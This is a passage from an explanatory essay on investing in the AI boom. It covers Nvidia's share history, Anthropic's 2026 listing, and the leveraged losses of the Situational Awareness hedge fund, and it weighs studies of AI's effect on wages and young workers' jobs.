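Nvidia has been the most profitable large investment of the AI boom so far, with its shares rising about thirteenfold between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. It could not have been on Naam's list, because it first sold shares to the public in January 1999, when it made graphics chips for video games. The share price fell by about 90% in 2002, by about 85% in 2007 and 2008, and by two-thirds in 2021 and 2022. Probably few people who bought in 1999 held on through those falls because they foresaw the AI boom.

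Owners of an S&P 500 fund held Nvidia without having to foresee anything, because the company had been in the index since November 2001, when it replaced the energy company Enron.

An index fund also carries more AI risk than it used to, so somebody who buys one to avoid betting on AI is still making a sizeable bet on it. On 4 December 2026, the S&P 500 fell 1.5% even though more of its shares rose than fell, because Nvidia and a few other AI companies are now so large. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that their losses wiped out the market's gain for the week.

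The companies that make the leading AI models were mostly closed to ordinary investors while their value grew fastest. People could own a little of them indirectly by buying shares in Amazon or Google, which had invested in Anthropic, or in Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI. Venture capital firms could invest directly, and one of them, Sound Ventures, turned $435 million into an Anthropic stake worth $7 billion, according to a headline in Fortune.

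Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. The shares reached a high of $115.10 on the first day and a low of $73.85 on 25 November, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026). A buyer who paid the highest price was down 36% within a week. By 4 December, Fortune reported, the shares stood about 45% above the $83 offer price, which put that buyer slightly ahead. Existing shareholders may be able to sell up to 303 million more shares from 15 December.

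### A believer who was right and nearly ruined

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a bold case for investing in AI. His 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, argued that governments and investors underestimated how fast AI would change the economy, and he started a hedge fund of the same name. Buchwald (2026) reports in *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained* that the fund grew from hundreds of millions of dollars to tens of billions in about two years.

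The fund borrowed heavily to buy more shares. If an investor has $1 and borrows $2, she holds $3 of shares, so a 10% fall costs her 30% of her own money and a fall of one-third costs her all of it. Long before that, the lenders will demand more cash, and if she doesn't have it she must sell shares.

In July 2026 the Nasdaq 100 index fell about 10%, and several disclosed holdings of Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund fell more than 35%, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness unwinds hedge fund with up to $24B*. The banks demanded more cash, and the fund had to sell most of its listed shares to a rival, Citadel, at a steep discount. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* points out that the boom he had predicted in data centres, chips and power was happening, and that some of the shares recovered soon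 after he sold.

Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) reports that the fund gained 439% in the first half of the year and then lost 65% in the third quarter. It was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September.

Investors who put money in later did far worse. Suppose somebody invested $100 in January, saw it grow to $539 by the end of June, and then added another $539. By the end of September, her $1,078 had shrunk to $377. She had lost 41% of the $639 she paid in, although the fund had almost doubled since January. Days before the crisis, Aschenbrenner had invited investors to add money by 1 August.

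He told them afterwards that the fund "should never have been at risk", and remained very optimistic about Anthropic. According to IBTimes UK, his fund projects that Anthropic's annual revenue rate will reach between $420 billion and $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027. Analysts expect revenue of $130 billion for the whole of that year. Growing sales would make the year-end rate higher than the year's total, but they can't explain a gap this wide. Investors who agree that AI will be transformative can still value the same company at amounts that differ several-fold.

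### Have wages fallen?

Hanson, Todd and Trammell recommended owning capital mainly because they expected machines to take over human work. That hasn't happened yet on a scale that shows in average pay. The hourly pay of ordinary American workers rose by about a quarter after inflation between 1997 and 2025, which is slow growth over 28 years but not the collapse that Hanson's argument implies.

The share of income going to capital has risen, as forecasters expected, from about 37% of American business output in 2000 to 46% in late 2025. Most of the rise came before 2015, too early for modern AI to have caused it. Economists have blamed cheap imports, weaker trade unions, the growing power of large companies and earlier kinds of automation.

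Capital's larger share of output helped shareholders but explains only part of their gains, none of which required a singularity. American output nearly doubled after inflation between 1997 and 2025, and capital's share of it grew by about a quarter. Together, these changes would raise capital owners' income about 2.4-fold, but the S&P 500's price rose about 3.6-fold. The rest came from sources such as profits earned abroad, companies buying back their own shares, and investors paying more for each dollar of profit.

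The best evidence that AI is already hurting some workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to the least exposed jobs. Employment of young software developers fell nearly 20%. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and pay hardly changed.

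Another possible explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. The three economists tried to rule this out by comparing exposed and unexposed workers within the same company, since a company in trouble should cut both. They also found that the losses were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do the work for them rather than as an assistant. Their explanation is that AI has learned what is in textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, but much less of what people learn on the job. That is plausible, although a company might also cut junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI.

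Other researchers looked at whole occupations and found almost no effect from AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with official records of their pay and hours. They found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time but had no measurable effect on earnings or hours through 2024, and they ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet arrived, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. Anthropic's own economists reported in March 2026 that unemployment had not risen systematically among the most exposed workers, though they saw tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into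 exposed occupations.

The two sets of results are more compatible than they first seem. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of the workers in an occupation, a 13% fall in their employment reduces the total by only about 1%, too little to stand out from ordinary fluctuations. Danish employers may also have reacted later than American ones. Nearly all of this evidence predates AI agents that could do several days of programming on their own, so it doesn't show how those agents are affecting jobs now. American employment figures published on 4 December 2026 were surprisingly weak, but one month's figures have many possible causes.

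If the Stanford economists are right, AI is hurting the people with the most future pay to lose and the fewest shares to make up for it. A 45-year-old programmer with a pension fund has so far kept her salary and profited from the boom, including the thirteenfold rise in Nvidia's shares, while a 23-year-old who can't find a first programming job has no salary to save from and so hasn't shared in those gains.
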